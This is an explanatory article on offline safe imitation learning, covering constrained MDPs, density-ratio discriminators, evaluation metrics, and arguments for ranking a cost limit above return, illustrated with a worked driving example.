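# Offline Safe Imitation Learning: Putting a Cost Limit Before Return

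## What is offline safe imitation learning?

Offline safe imitation learning trains a controller, such as the software that steers a robot or a car, from recordings of past behaviour while holding it to a limit on unsafe conduct. "Offline" means that the learner works from a fixed set of recordings and never tries anything out, on the real machine or in a simulator. "Imitation" means that the recordings carry no scores, so the learner has to infer what to do from what somebody else did. "Safe" means that unsafe steps carry a penalty, and keeping the total penalty under a set limit matters more than doing the task well.

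This is difficult because nobody has labelled the recordings as safe or unsafe. A large archive of human driving contains both careful and reckless drivers, and both kinds reach their destination. Until 2023, most imitation research had concentrated on copying experts. *SafeDICE*, presented by Jang, Kim and colleagues at NeurIPS that year, gave the problem the form that later work builds on. In this form, the learner has no certified expert to copy, only a few examples of what to avoid and a large set of recordings that mix good and bad behaviour.

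### States, actions and the cost limit

Offline safe imitation learning takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains controllers by trial and error. At each step, the controller observes a state s (for a car, its position, its speed and the colour of the light ahead) and takes an action a, such as braking. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each possible action in every state. The probabilities of moving to each new state depend only on the current state and action. An episode is one run from start to finish, and a recording of it is called a trajectory or demonstration.

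Two numbers grade every step. The reward r(s, a) measures progress at the task, and its total over an episode is the return. The cost c(s, a) is zero for a safe step and positive for an unsafe one. The cost limit b is the largest total cost that the designer will accept. Put together, these make a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which is the problem of finding the policy that solves

maximise E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ b

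where t counts the steps and E is the average over the episodes that the policy produces. Many algorithms also multiply the reward and the cost at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1 (typically 0.99), so that early steps count a little more than late ones.

*Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) is the standard source for this framework. It covers engineering systems in which one controller has several aims, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The controller optimises one aim and keeps the others within fixed bounds. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to express safety requirements for learning systems. It noted that people have to pick the limit, and the formalism does not help them choose it. *A Survey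 of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes reward maximisation under constraints as a common approach to safe reinforcement learning, though researchers write the constraint in many ways and have done little to work out how these versions relate.

The limit in this formula applies to an average, so with b = 10, a policy that incurs no cost in nine of every ten episodes and a cost of 100 in the tenth is within the limit. Ray and colleagues list stricter options, including a cap on the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds some amount, a cap on the average over the worst outcomes, and a separate cap at every state. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out that a bound on expected total cost does not explicitly address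 violations at individual states. They instead estimate, for each state, whether any policy could still avoid every future violation. Work on offline safe imitation still usually starts from the averaged limit. In *SafeMIL*, for example, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025) define a safe policy by the constraint above.

### What the learner has to work with

In this setting, the reward r and cost c exist, but the data does not include them. The learner receives two sets of trajectories, where each trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. The first is a small set labelled as non-preferred, meaning that its demonstrations earn a high return but break the cost limit. The second is a much larger unlabelled set that mixes non-preferred demonstrations with preferred ones, which earn a high return and keep to the limit. The learner does not know the unsafe share α, the fraction of the unlabelled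 set that is non-preferred.

The datasets vary widely in size. Jang and colleagues supplied 10 labelled and 2,000 unlabelled demonstrations for Walker, a simulated two-legged robot whose joints must not move too fast. They supplied 80 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled demonstrations for Cartpole, where a cart has to swing up a pole while staying within a set stretch of track. The *SafeMIL* experiments use 50 labelled and 200 unlabelled demonstrations.

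| | Ordinary imitation learning | Offline safe reinforcement learning | Offline safe imitation learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples labelled good | Yes, from an expert | Not needed | None |
| Examples labelled bad | None | Not needed | A few |
| Reward at each step | No | Yes | No |
| Cost at each step | No | Yes | No |
| Trial runs in training | In some methods | No | No |

Offline safe reinforcement learning, in the middle column, is the most closely related setting and the source of much of the data. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced DSRL, a benchmark with more than 75,000 trajectories from 38 simulated tasks in robot control and driving. Each step has a reward and a cost. For their imitation experiments, Burnwal and colleagues took trajectories from DSRL and removed the rewards and costs before training, so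 they can evaluate a policy against true costs that the learner never saw.

Jang and colleagues give two cases in which someone might have bad examples but no costs: investigators pull data from a car's accident recorder after a crash, and chatbot users report toxic replies. In both cases, people routinely collect the failures separately, so the failures need no further labeling. Burnwal and colleagues add recordings of drivers who run red lights or come too close to other vehicles. They also explain that costs are missing because it is hard to define a number for how toxic each turn of a conversation is, or how risky each movement of a surgical robot is. It is much easier to look at a whole trajectory and call it unacceptable. The chatbot case is only a motivating example in both works, since their experiments use simulated robots.

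Return gives little help in telling preferred demonstrations from non-preferred ones, at least in some datasets. In Jang and colleagues' data for Walker, a walking robot, the two groups have nearly the same average return (939.74 for preferred and 940.06 for non-preferred) but very different average costs (56.14 and 377.58). In other datasets, unsafe behaviour earns a higher return. The non-preferred demonstrations for a simulated swimming robot in *SafeMIL* have an average return of 209.89, compared with 128.99 for the preferred ones, so a learner that avoids the unsafe behaviour will probably lose some return.

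Splitting trajectories into preferred and non-preferred is a simplification. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) object in *OSIL* that real high-return trajectories have a wide range of costs, and they allow the unlabelled set (their "union" set) to contain any of them. The labels in the experiments can also be looser than the definitions suggest. *SafeMIL* labels a trajectory non-preferred if its total cost is in the dataset's top 25 per cent and its total reward is above the dataset's median, without using a particular cost limit.

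### A driving example

To illustrate the remaining tools, suppose that every recorded step of a car is one of three kinds: A, driving in a clear lane; B, driving on a shared road; and C, crossing a red light. Only C is unsafe. For preferred drivers, 70 per cent of steps are A, 28 per cent are B and 2 per cent are C. For non-preferred drivers, the shares are 10, 30 and 60 per cent. The unsafe share of the archive is 0.4.

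| Kind of step | Preferred, dP | Non-preferred, dN | Unlabelled, dU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear lane | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| B: shared road | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.288 |
| C: red light crossed | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.252 |

Each column is a stationary distribution, the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each state-action pair. Its formal definition is

dπ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

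The sum adds the probabilities of meeting the pair (s, a) at each step from step 0, with later steps discounted. The factor 1 − γ scales the result so that the shares of all pairs add up to 1. The unlabelled column is a weighted mixture of the other two, dU = (1 − α)dP + α dN. For red lights, the unlabelled share is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.252.

Stationary distributions are useful because they turn return and cost into simple sums. A policy's expected discounted cost is Σ dπ(s, a) c(s, a), divided by 1 − γ. If crossing a red light costs 1 and everything else is free, the preferred drivers incur 0.02 per step on average, the non-preferred drivers 0.60 and the whole archive 0.252. We can also recover a policy from its distribution. The probability of action a in state s is dπ(s, a) divided by the total share of time spent in s. A table of shares belongs to a policy only if it satisfies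 the Bellman flow constraint, which requires the time spent in each state to match the rate at which episodes start or arrive there.

### Copying the archive

The simplest way to learn from recordings is behaviour cloning, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. The state is the input, the recorded action is the correct answer, and training adjusts the policy to minimise

E[ −log π(a | s) ]

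over the recorded pairs. The loss is small when the policy gives high probability to the actions in the data.

Cloning the driving archive reproduces its mixture of behaviour. The Bellman flow constraint is linear, so a mixture of two valid stationary distributions with the same starting conditions is also valid and corresponds to a single policy. Perfect cloning recovers that policy, which crosses the red light in about 25 per cent of its steps, more than twelve times as often as the preferred drivers. More data of the same kind would not help, because the clone already copies the mixture accurately.

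In practice, cloned policies also suffer from compounding errors, as *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) describes. A small mistake takes the car into a situation that is rare in the recordings, where the policy has had little training. Its next mistake is therefore likely to be larger, and over a long episode the car can drift far from anything in the data.

Weighted behaviour cloning addresses the mixture by multiplying the loss on each recorded pair by a weight w(s, a), so that some examples count more than others. In the driving example, the weights dP/dU are 1.52 for A, 0.97 for B and 0.08 for C. They would turn dU into dP, and the clone would then drive like the preferred drivers. But the learner has no sample of dP alone, so it has to estimate this ratio indirectly.

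### Comparing two distributions

Methods in this field need a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and most of them use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

KL(p‖q) is the average, over samples from p, of the log ratio of p's probability to q's. It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. It has no upper bound and grows large when p puts weight where q has almost none. The order of p and q matters: in the driving example, using natural logarithms, KL(dU‖dP) is 0.45 and KL(dP‖dU) is 0.24. The 0.45 comes almost entirely from the red lights, which are 12.6 times as common in the archive as among preferred drivers.

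Jang and colleagues formulate standard imitation as finding the policy that minimises KL(dπ‖dP). Behaviour cloning also minimises a KL divergence, in this case between the policy behind the data, πU, and the learned policy, π. In *OSIL*, Burnwal and colleagues write the average divergence as the mean of log( πU(a | s) / π(a | s) ) over the recorded state-action pairs. Because πU stays fixed during training, the only way to reduce this mean is to raise log π(a | s) on the recorded actions, which is what minimising the cloning loss does.

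In the toy example the shares can be read off a table. A real robot's state consists of many continuous measurements, and estimating the density of such data directly is impractical. Estimating the ratio of two densities is easier, because a classifier can do it, and as Seo and colleagues note, classification copes better with many dimensions. The classifier is called a discriminator. It sees state-action pairs from the non-preferred set and from the unlabelled set, and outputs a number c(s, a) between 0 and 1 for how likely the pair is to come from the non-preferred set. (This c is a classifier's output and has nothing to do with the cost.) In *SafeDICE* training maximises

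E over dN [ log c(s, a) ] + E over dU [ log(1 − c(s, a)) ]

For a single pair the quantity to maximise is dN log c + dU log(1 − c). Its slope is dN/c − dU/(1 − c), and setting that to zero gives the best possible output:

c*(s, a) = dN(s, a) / ( dU(s, a) + dN(s, a) )

A little rearrangement then yields the density ratio, dN/dU = c*/(1 − c*). Neither density appears anywhere in the training procedure.

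On the driving data, an ideal discriminator outputs 0.18 for A, 0.51 for B and 0.70 for C, which correspond to ratios of 0.22, 1.04 and 2.38. Red-light crossings (C) are therefore 2.38 times as common in the labelled set as in the archive. Crossing a red light is plainly unsafe, but C's score is well below 1 because the archive also contains many crossings. A trained discriminator only approximates these values, perhaps roughly when it has just 10 or 50 labelled trajectories.

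### How researchers score a policy

After training, researchers run the policy in a simulator that does record rewards and costs. Jang and colleagues generate 500 trajectories from each policy, repeat the training five times, and report four measures.

- Normalised return is the average return on a scale fixed by reference values. Its main purpose here is to expose degeneration, where a policy avoids unsafe behaviour by ceasing to do the task or by acting unlike anything in the data.
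- Average cost is the mean total cost per episode, the quantity that the CMDP limits.
- The violation ratio is the fraction of episodes whose total cost exceeds the limit.
- CVaR cost, short for conditional value at risk, is the average cost of the worst k per cent of episodes. Jang and colleagues use the worst 10 per cent, Burnwal and colleagues the worst 20.

Plain cloning on Walker shows why one number is not enough to judge a policy. The cloned policy has a normalised return of 98.41, close to the top of the scale, so return alone reveals no problem. Its average cost is 152.25 and its violation ratio is 0.22, meaning that nearly four in five episodes stay within the limit. But the worst tenth of episodes have an average cost of 531.07 and account for about a third of the policy's total cost. Those episodes probably matter most to someone deciding whether to let the robot near people.

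Comparing costs between papers requires care because "normalised cost" has at least three meanings. Liu and colleagues divide the average cost by the limit, as do Seo and colleagues, so a policy is safe when the result is at most 1. *SafeMIL* subtracts the cost of a reference policy, trained by an offline safe reinforcement learning algorithm with the true rewards and costs, from the policy's cost. *OSIL* also sets zero at the cost of such a reference policy, and sets 1 at the maximum cost of an episode.

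Suppose a policy costs 30 per episode, the limit is 25, the reference policy costs 20 and the maximum is 220. The policy's normalised cost is 1.2 on the scale of Liu and colleagues, 10 in *SafeMIL* and 0.05 in *OSIL*. Only the first number shows that the policy breaks the limit. If the reference policy is flawed, scores measured against it are also flawed. In *SafeMIL*, plain cloning of the mixed data has a normalised cost of −10.69 on a task in which a simulated robot presses a series of buttons. This means the clone had a lower cost than the reference policy, but it doesn't show whether either was safe.

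## Why should a cost limit come before return?

Jang and colleagues motivate offline safe imitation by saying that satisfying safety constraints is more important than maximising return in many real-world settings, but they do not argue for this claim. It needs an argument because a designer could instead subtract a penalty for unsafe steps from the reward and let training find the best balance.

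### Three ways to rank policies

Suppose that a self-driving car can follow policy X, with a return of 100 and a cost of 40 in every episode, or the more careful policy Y, with a return of 90 and a cost of 20. It can also stay parked, with a return and a cost of zero. The cost limit is 25. A designer could rank these options in several ways:

- A weighted sum gives each policy the score return − λ × cost, and the highest score wins. The penalty λ is the amount of return that the designer would give up to avoid one unit of cost.
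- A cost limit rules out every policy with an expected cost above 25, and the highest return among the rest wins. This is the CMDP.
- A lexicographic order works like a dictionary: cost comes first, and return matters only when two costs are equal.

| Rule | Choice | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, λ below 0.5 | X | 100 | 40 |
| Weighted sum, λ from 0.5 to 4.5 | Y | 90 | 20 |
| Weighted sum, λ above 4.5 | Parked | 0 | 0 |
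| Limit of 25, one policy for all episodes | Y | 90 | 20 |
| Limit of 25, random choice allowed | X in 25% of episodes, Y in 75% | 92.5 | 25 |
| Lexicographic order | Parked | 0 | 0 |

The weighted sum switches from X to Y at λ = 0.5, where 100 − 40λ equals 90 − 20λ. The car can get a slightly higher return than Y and still meet the limit by choosing X or Y at random before each episode. If it runs X in a quarter of episodes, its expected return is 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 90 = 92.5 and its expected cost is 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 20 = 25, which is exactly the limit.

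The lexicographic order is the most literal reading of "safety comes first". In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) work out which preferences lead to such an order. Their key assumption, "Safety First", is that some outcome is so bad that a gamble with any chance of it is worse than every gamble without it. They acknowledge that lexicographic objectives only suit goals that cannot be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice. Driving requires a trade-off, because every trip carries some chance of a fatal crash, and a lexicographic order would therefore rule out driving at all.

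A cost limit puts safety before return only until the limit is met. Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost further doesn't make the system meaningfully safer. When they compare trained agents, they rank every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that keeps to it, regardless of return. A designer whose agent is within the limit is free to pursue return. The claim that safety matters more than return is therefore plausible if it means getting the cost under a limit such as 25 first, but much less plausible if it means always preferring the lower cost.

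### Why not put a price on unsafe steps?

The main practical objection to a weighted sum is that nobody knows which penalty to use. Ray and colleagues point out that a designer can't translate a desired level of safety into a value of λ and check that value before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing useful. In the example, moving λ from 0.51 to 0.49 doubles the cost from 20 to 40. We can predict this jump because we know the return and cost of every option, but a designer working with a real robot doesn't have that information.

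Ray and colleagues also object that a fixed penalty does not keep an agent safe while it is still learning. This objection applies to agents that learn by trial and error, but not to offline learning, where the policy does not act until training is over.

A weighted sum can also miss good policies. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) note in *Scalar reward is not enough* that some of the best trade-offs between two goals may not win under any linear weighting. Suppose the car has another policy, Z, with a return of 92 and a cost of 25 in every episode. At λ = 0.5, X and Y both score 80 and Z scores 79.5. X beats Z at any lower penalty, and Y beats Z at any higher one. So no penalty selects Z, although it has the highest return of any single policy within the limit and its cost never exceeds 25.

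Vamplew and colleagues add that an agent that tracks its goals separately can adapt quickly when priorities change. If a regulator lowers the cost limit from 25 to 20, the agent can still use its separate records of return and cost, without the recalculation that a single combined score would need.

A weighted sum can still work in some cases. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that a simple scalar reward may be enough for a specific task when the environment is known and fixed. If the only options are X, Y and the parked car, any penalty between 0.5 and 4.5 gives a sensible answer.

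### The price inside a limit

A limit also implies a price, so the two approaches are closer than they look. The standard way to solve a constrained problem is to form the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = return(π) − λ ( cost(π) − b ),  with λ ≥ 0

Here λ is a Lagrange multiplier, which acts like the penalty above, except that training adjusts it. Training changes the policy to raise L and changes λ to lower L. When the cost is above the limit, the bracket is positive, so λ goes up, and it goes down when the cost is below the limit.

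In the example, λ settles at 0.5, which is the return gained for each extra unit of allowed cost. If the limit rises from 25 to 26, the car can run X in 30 per cent of episodes instead of 25, and its return rises from 92.5 to 93. λ is 0.5 for any limit between 20 and 40. Below 20, the car has to mix Y with staying parked, and λ is 4.5. Above 40, λ is zero because X is already within the limit.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) explains why a weighted sum of return and cost can't replace a cost limit, even with the right weight λ. At λ = 0.5, X scores 100 − 0.5 × 15 = 92.5 and Y scores 90 + 0.5 × 5 = 92.5, and every mixture of them scores the same. A learner trained with this weight could therefore choose X alone, whose cost of 40 exceeds the limit, and still maximize the weighted sum.

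The tie also causes trouble during training. When λ is a little under 0.5, the learner switches to X and the cost goes over the limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes 0.5, the learner switches to Y, the cost falls, and λ comes down. Szepesvári simulated a problem with one state and two actions, in which the best policy takes each action half the time. The policy converged when λ changed faster than the policy did, but kept swinging between the two actions when the policy changed faster. According to Szepesvári, nearly all the papers on learning in CMDPs that updated λ and the policy at different speeds had updated the policy faster.

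### Can a single reward express a limit?

This reflects a more general dispute about the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a reward function can encode only goals whose values are all comparable on a common scale. Somebody who thinks that no number of faster journeys makes up for an injury does not have such a goal.

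*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) lists the exact conditions that preferences must meet for such a reward to exist. Cost limits break at least two of them. One is independence, which means that if you prefer A to B, mixing each with the same third option in the same proportions should not change your preference. Y ranks above X because X exceeds the cost limit of 25. Suppose the car now spends half of its episodes parked. Half X and half parked gives a return of 50 and a cost of 20, while half Y and half parked gives 45 and 10. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the one with X ranks higher. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal in a small environment with two actions.

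The other condition is continuity, which requires a break-even point between good and bad options. The best mixture, with its return of 92.5, ranks above Y. Adding even a tiny amount of X raises the mixture's cost above 25 and moves it below Y, so there is no amount of X at which the mixture and Y rank equally.

Bowling and colleagues conclude that CMDPs do not always fit their account of goals. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) instead takes the same conflict as evidence against the reward hypothesis, using the example of an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a survival budget. An optimal policy for such a goal may need to be random, whereas a scalar reward always has at least one deterministic optimal policy.

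I think the reversal counts against a limit on average cost, since leaving some cars in the garage shouldn't make reckless driving by the others more acceptable. But some ways of putting safety first avoid this problem. Shakerinava and colleagues point out that lexicographic orders violate continuity but satisfy independence.

### Average, tail and every episode

The mixture of X and Y satisfies the limit on average but breaks it in 25 per cent of episodes. Staying within the limit in the other episodes does not protect a passenger in one that breaks it. Szepesvári also worries that random decisions are hard to justify or explain in applications such as autonomous driving.

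A limit on the average also lets safe situations offset dangerous ones. In an example from Szepesvári, episodes start in either a left or a right state. Moving from left to right earns a reward but counts as −1 on a safety score, while staying in the right state counts as +1, and the average score must not fall below zero. If 60 per cent of episodes start on the left, the best policy stays there a third of the time. If 80 per cent do, it has to stay there three quarters of the time. The left state is equally dangerous in both cases, but the policy treats it differently because of how other episodes begin.

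Designers who dislike this can use one of the stricter limits mentioned earlier, which cap the probability of a violation (a chance constraint, Pr(total cost > b) ≤ δ), the CVaR cost, or the expected cost at every state (E[c(s, a)] ≤ d for all s). They can also require the total cost to stay at or below b in every episode. The table shows how much return the car in the example would give up under the limits on whole episodes, if it can only choose between X and Y.

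| What must stay within the limit | Largest share of X | Return | Average cost | Episodes above 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 25% | 92.5 | 25 | 25% |
| Cost in at least 90% of episodes | 10% | 91 | 22 | 10% |
| Average of the worst 10% of episodes | 2.5% | 90.25 | 20.5 | 2.5% |
| Cost in every episode | 0% | 90 | 20 | 0% |

For the CVaR row, the worst 10 per cent of episodes must average 25. A quarter of them can be X, because 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 20 = 25, so X can make up 2.5 per cent of all episodes. The chance constraint allows more of X because it doesn't depend on how far an episode goes over the limit, so a cost of 4,000 counts the same as a cost of 26.

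In this example, applying the limit to every episode reduces return by only 2.5, which seems well worth it. A per-episode limit also removes the reversal from the previous section, because half X and half parked still breaks the limit in half of all episodes and so ranks below half Y and half parked. The reduction in return could be much larger in a task where even careful policies occasionally have a bad episode. If every useful policy has some chance of a total cost above 25, a per-episode limit rules them all out.

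A chance constraint needs no new theory because we can write it as a limit on an expected cost. If we assign a new cost of 1 to each episode whose total cost exceeds 25, and 0 to every other episode, the expected value of the new cost is the probability of a violation. The policy then needs the running total of its original costs as an input, so that it can act more cautiously as the total approaches the limit. This is awkward in offline safe imitation because the recordings don't include costs.

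A total also doesn't show how severe each step was. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from Ray and colleagues, any step with an unsafe interaction has a cost of 1 by default. A total of 20 can therefore mean twenty steps of brushing against a fragile vase or twenty steps inside a dangerous area. If some steps are unacceptable in themselves, the designer has to give them a higher cost or limit them separately.

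### Limits in medicine and on the road

Diabetes care has explicit limits of this kind. Automated insulin pumps are designed to keep blood sugar in a healthy range, but too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which can lead to seizures or loss of consciousness. In 2019 an international panel recommended that most people with diabetes spend more than 70 per cent of the time between 70 and 180 mg/dL, less than 4 per cent below 70, and less than 1 per cent below 54. For older and high-risk patients, the panel lowered the limit on time below 70 mg/dL from 4 per cent to 1 per cent, and the target for time in range from 70 per cent to 50 per cent.

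Time in range is the return, and time with low blood glucose is the cost. For the patients whom a low would harm most, the panel accepted much less time in range in exchange for a tighter limit on lows. It also set a stricter limit on the more dangerous lows, which a single average would not distinguish from milder ones. But the limits are above zero, so the panel did not use a lexicographic order, which would minimize lows before considering time in range. That order could favor a pump that never delivered insulin, which would cause no lows but would kill a patient with type 1 diabetes.

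In driving, the limit can come from a regulator. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. The crash was not the only reason, since the department also said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Still, the suspension shows why even a self-interested operator might rank safety above return, because driverless taxis can't earn money without a permit.

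Neither system learned by offline safe imitation. The cases support the claim that some deployments put a limit before return, but they do not show how many do.

### Objections

One objection is that a safety-first method will learn to do nothing, because doing nothing is usually safe. It isn't always safe, as with the insulin pump or a car that stops on a motorway. The objection is a good argument against minimising cost, but the goal in a CMDP is the highest return within the limit, and the parked car scores 90 points less than Y. The worry is still justified in practice. Seo and colleagues report that three offline safe reinforcement learning methods kept to the limit on 30 to 35 of 38 tasks but gave up a notable amount of return, even when the data already contained safe trajectories with high returns. A method that meets the limit therefore still has to be judged on its return.

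A more serious objection is that people routinely accept risk to save time. They drive to work when they could walk, and governments put a money value on the deaths that a new road layout would prevent. On this view, every limit implies an exchange rate between cost and return, which should be stated openly. A hard limit can also give absurd results for policies that barely exceed it. For example, under a limit of 25, a policy with a cost of 25.1 and a return of 1,000 loses to one with a cost of 25 and a return of 1.

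I find this convincing when the same person bears the risk and gets the benefit, and when somebody can measure both. Often neither condition holds. The pedestrian gains nothing from a faster taxi, so the passenger's willingness to pay for speed is a poor guide to how much risk the pedestrian should face. A limit is also easier to state and check than an exchange rate between risk and return. An inspector can count how often a car crosses red lights, but would struggle to find out what exchange rate its designers used. The sensible compromise is to set a limit, calculate the exchange rate it implies where possible, and reconsider the limit if that rate looks absurd.

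A limit can also be infeasible. If the car has to make deliveries and the limit is 15, neither X nor Y meets it. The cost then stays above the limit under every policy, so the Lagrangian's λ grows without bound and training ends up minimising cost alone. With a single limit and a known environment, a designer can easily check feasibility by finding the lowest achievable cost and comparing it with b. Szepesvári shows that the check becomes NP-hard in general if the policy must be deterministic, so no known method is efficient on all large problems. An offline imitation learner can't run either check directly because it has neither the costs nor a model of the environment.

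If no policy meets the limit, I don't think that is a reason to prefer a weighted sum, which would still select X or Y without showing that both are too dangerous. The designer should want to know that the limit can't be met, and can then change the car, restrict where it drives, or decide not to deploy it.

Critics say that constraints only move the problem of specifying what we want, since somebody still has to write the cost function and may get it wrong. Ray and colleagues reply that a learner can infer costs from human data, just as it can infer rewards. They also conjecture that rules about what to avoid will transfer better between tasks. For example, "do not hit a person" applies when assembling any product, while a reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another.

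Offline safe imitation learns what to avoid from data. Its labels suit a limit better than a penalty that return can offset, because a person who reports a toxic reply is saying that it was unacceptable, not how much usefulness would have made up for it. But the labels don't specify a numerical limit, such as 25. In *SafeMIL*, for example, Burnwal and colleagues learn a cost between 0 and 1 for each step. The scale of this cost comes from training, so a threshold on it has no fixed relation to the true limit.

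## Why is avoiding unsafe behaviour harder than copying good behaviour?

A learner that copies an expert improves as its behaviour gets closer to the recordings. In offline safe imitation, the labelled recordings show only what to avoid, not what to do instead. Jang and colleagues call this very challenging compared with standard imitation. The difficulty has several separate causes, and a method can deal with one and still fail because of another.

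### Bad examples give no target

Suppose a car at a junction can take ten different actions, only one of which is right. A recording of a good driver shows which one it is, while a recording of a bad driver rules out one action and leaves nine. If all ten were equally likely to be right beforehand, the good example gives log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information and the bad one gives log₂(10/9) ≈ 0.15 bits. The gap is even wider for a continuous action such as a steering angle, because ruling out one angle leaves infinitely many.

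There are also more ways to fail than to succeed. Burnwal and colleagues note in *OSIL* that a robot can earn a low return by standing still, moving back and forth, circling, or heading anywhere except towards the goal. A small labelled set can't cover all of these. They tested this on two navigation tasks by putting low-return trajectories into the non-preferred set, which left high-cost behaviour under-represented. None of the methods they tried, including their own, learned a safe policy. With the usual labels, they varied the size of the non-preferred set on one task, and results gradually worsened as it shrank from 50 trajectories to 5. They also warn that an agent may not learn to avoid kinds of unsafe behaviour missing from the data.

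### Getting as far away as possible

Standard imitation minimises KL(dπ‖dP), which is zero when the learner behaves exactly like the preferred policy. Jang and colleagues reject the obvious counterpart for bad examples, which is to maximise KL(dπ‖dN), the distance from the non-preferred policy. Their reason is that the KL divergence has no upper bound, so training can drive it towards infinity.

The problem appears if we add a fourth kind of step, D, to the driving example, where D means leaving the road. Hardly anybody does this, so let dN(D) be one in a million. If a policy only takes one kind of step, x, its divergence from the non-preferred drivers is log(1/dN(x)).

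| Behaviour | KL from dN |
|---|---|
| Always C (red light crossed) | 0.5 |
| Always B (shared road) | 1.2 |
| The preferred drivers' mixture | 1.3 |
| Always A (clear lane) | 2.3 |
| 90% A and 10% D | 3.1 |
| Always D, if dN(D) is one in a million | 13.8 |
| Always D, if dN(D) is one in a million million | 27.6 |

The objective correctly ranks crossing red lights lowest, but it ranks leaving the road highest, far above good drivers' behaviour. Even a car that leaves the road in only a tenth of its steps scores higher than one that keeps perfectly to its lane.

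D scores well only because it is rare, and its exact score depends on how rare it is, becoming infinite if its share of steps is exactly zero. We can't tell from the recordings how rare D is. Fifty trajectories of 1,000 steps contain 50,000 steps, so D would probably not appear in them whether its true share was one in a million or one in a million million.

Rarity has the opposite effect on a learner that copies. If the preferred drivers also leave the road once in a million steps, always choosing D has a divergence of 13.8 from them too, but this learner is trying to minimise the divergence. Copying therefore penalises unfamiliar behaviour, whereas maximising the distance from bad examples rewards it.

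Jang and colleagues also give a version with a second term that keeps the policy close to the unlabelled set, but a small weight on this term isn't enough. If D is equally rare in that set and the weight is 0.5, always choosing D still scores 13.8 − 6.9 = 6.9, compared with 1.9 for always choosing A. In *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025) prove that a large enough weight on staying close to good data can make such an objective well behaved.

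### The archive contains the same unsafe behaviour

The bad examples in the unlabelled set can far outnumber the labelled ones. If the unsafe share were 0.4, an unlabelled set of 2,000 demonstrations (the size that Jang and colleagues used for Walker) would include 800 non-preferred ones, while the labelled set for that task had 10. A learner that treated the whole unlabelled set as good would have 80 times as many examples for the unsafe behaviour as against it.

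The two datasets alone do not determine the unsafe share α. Rearranging the mixture formula gives dP = (dU − α dN)/(1 − α), so every assumed value of α implies a different picture of the preferred drivers:

| Assumed unsafe share | A: clear lane | B: shared road | C: red light crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 0.288 | 0.252 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.285 | 0.165 |
| 0.4 (the true value) | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

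All three rows fit the recordings exactly. Good drivers might cross red lights in 2 per cent of their steps or in 25 per cent, and more data of the same kind would not show which. SafeDICE needs an extra assumption to choose a value. A labelled set of good demonstrations would remove the ambiguity, because it would be a direct sample of dP.

The difference between the two sets can also be small. In the *OSIL* data for the simulated swimming robot, the non-preferred trajectories have an average cost of 155.44 and the unlabelled ones 110.42, or about 70 per cent as much. The difference is much larger for the walking robot, where the averages are 615.98 and 125.34.

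### Good and bad drivers do many of the same things

Non-preferred demonstrations earn a high return, so they contain plenty of competent behaviour. In the driving example, non-preferred drivers spend 30 per cent of their steps on shared roads and preferred drivers spend 28 per cent. A learner that avoids everything in the non-preferred demonstrations would give up shared roads, and would never arrive if its destination were on one. Because both groups use shared roads, the objective gave preferred drivers no credit for their time there, which is why always driving in a clear lane beat the preferred mixture in the table of divergences.

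Jang and colleagues illustrate this with a gridworld. The preferred policy reaches the goal by going right and the non-preferred policy by going down, but the two behave alike in some places. The learner has to drop the downward route and keep the behaviour the two policies share. Plain cloning followed both routes. Another method they tested subtracts a model of the non-preferred behaviour from a model of the archive, and it sometimes behaved unlike any of the demonstrations.

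The same action can be safe in one state and unsafe in another. Braking hard is right when a pedestrian steps out but dangerous on a busy motorway. The learner therefore has to judge the state and the action together, which it can do only if the data includes the details that make the action safe or unsafe. If the data omits the colour of the traffic light, crossing on red looks the same as crossing on green.

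### One label covers a whole trajectory

A trajectory can be labelled bad even though most of its steps are harmless. If 20 of its 1,000 steps are unsafe, the learner has to find those 20 among 980 harmless ones. This is an example of credit assignment, the problem of working out which steps were responsible for an outcome. Copying good behaviour is easier because nearly every step of a preferred trajectory is worth copying, so a good label on a trajectory of the same length provides about 1,000 useful examples.

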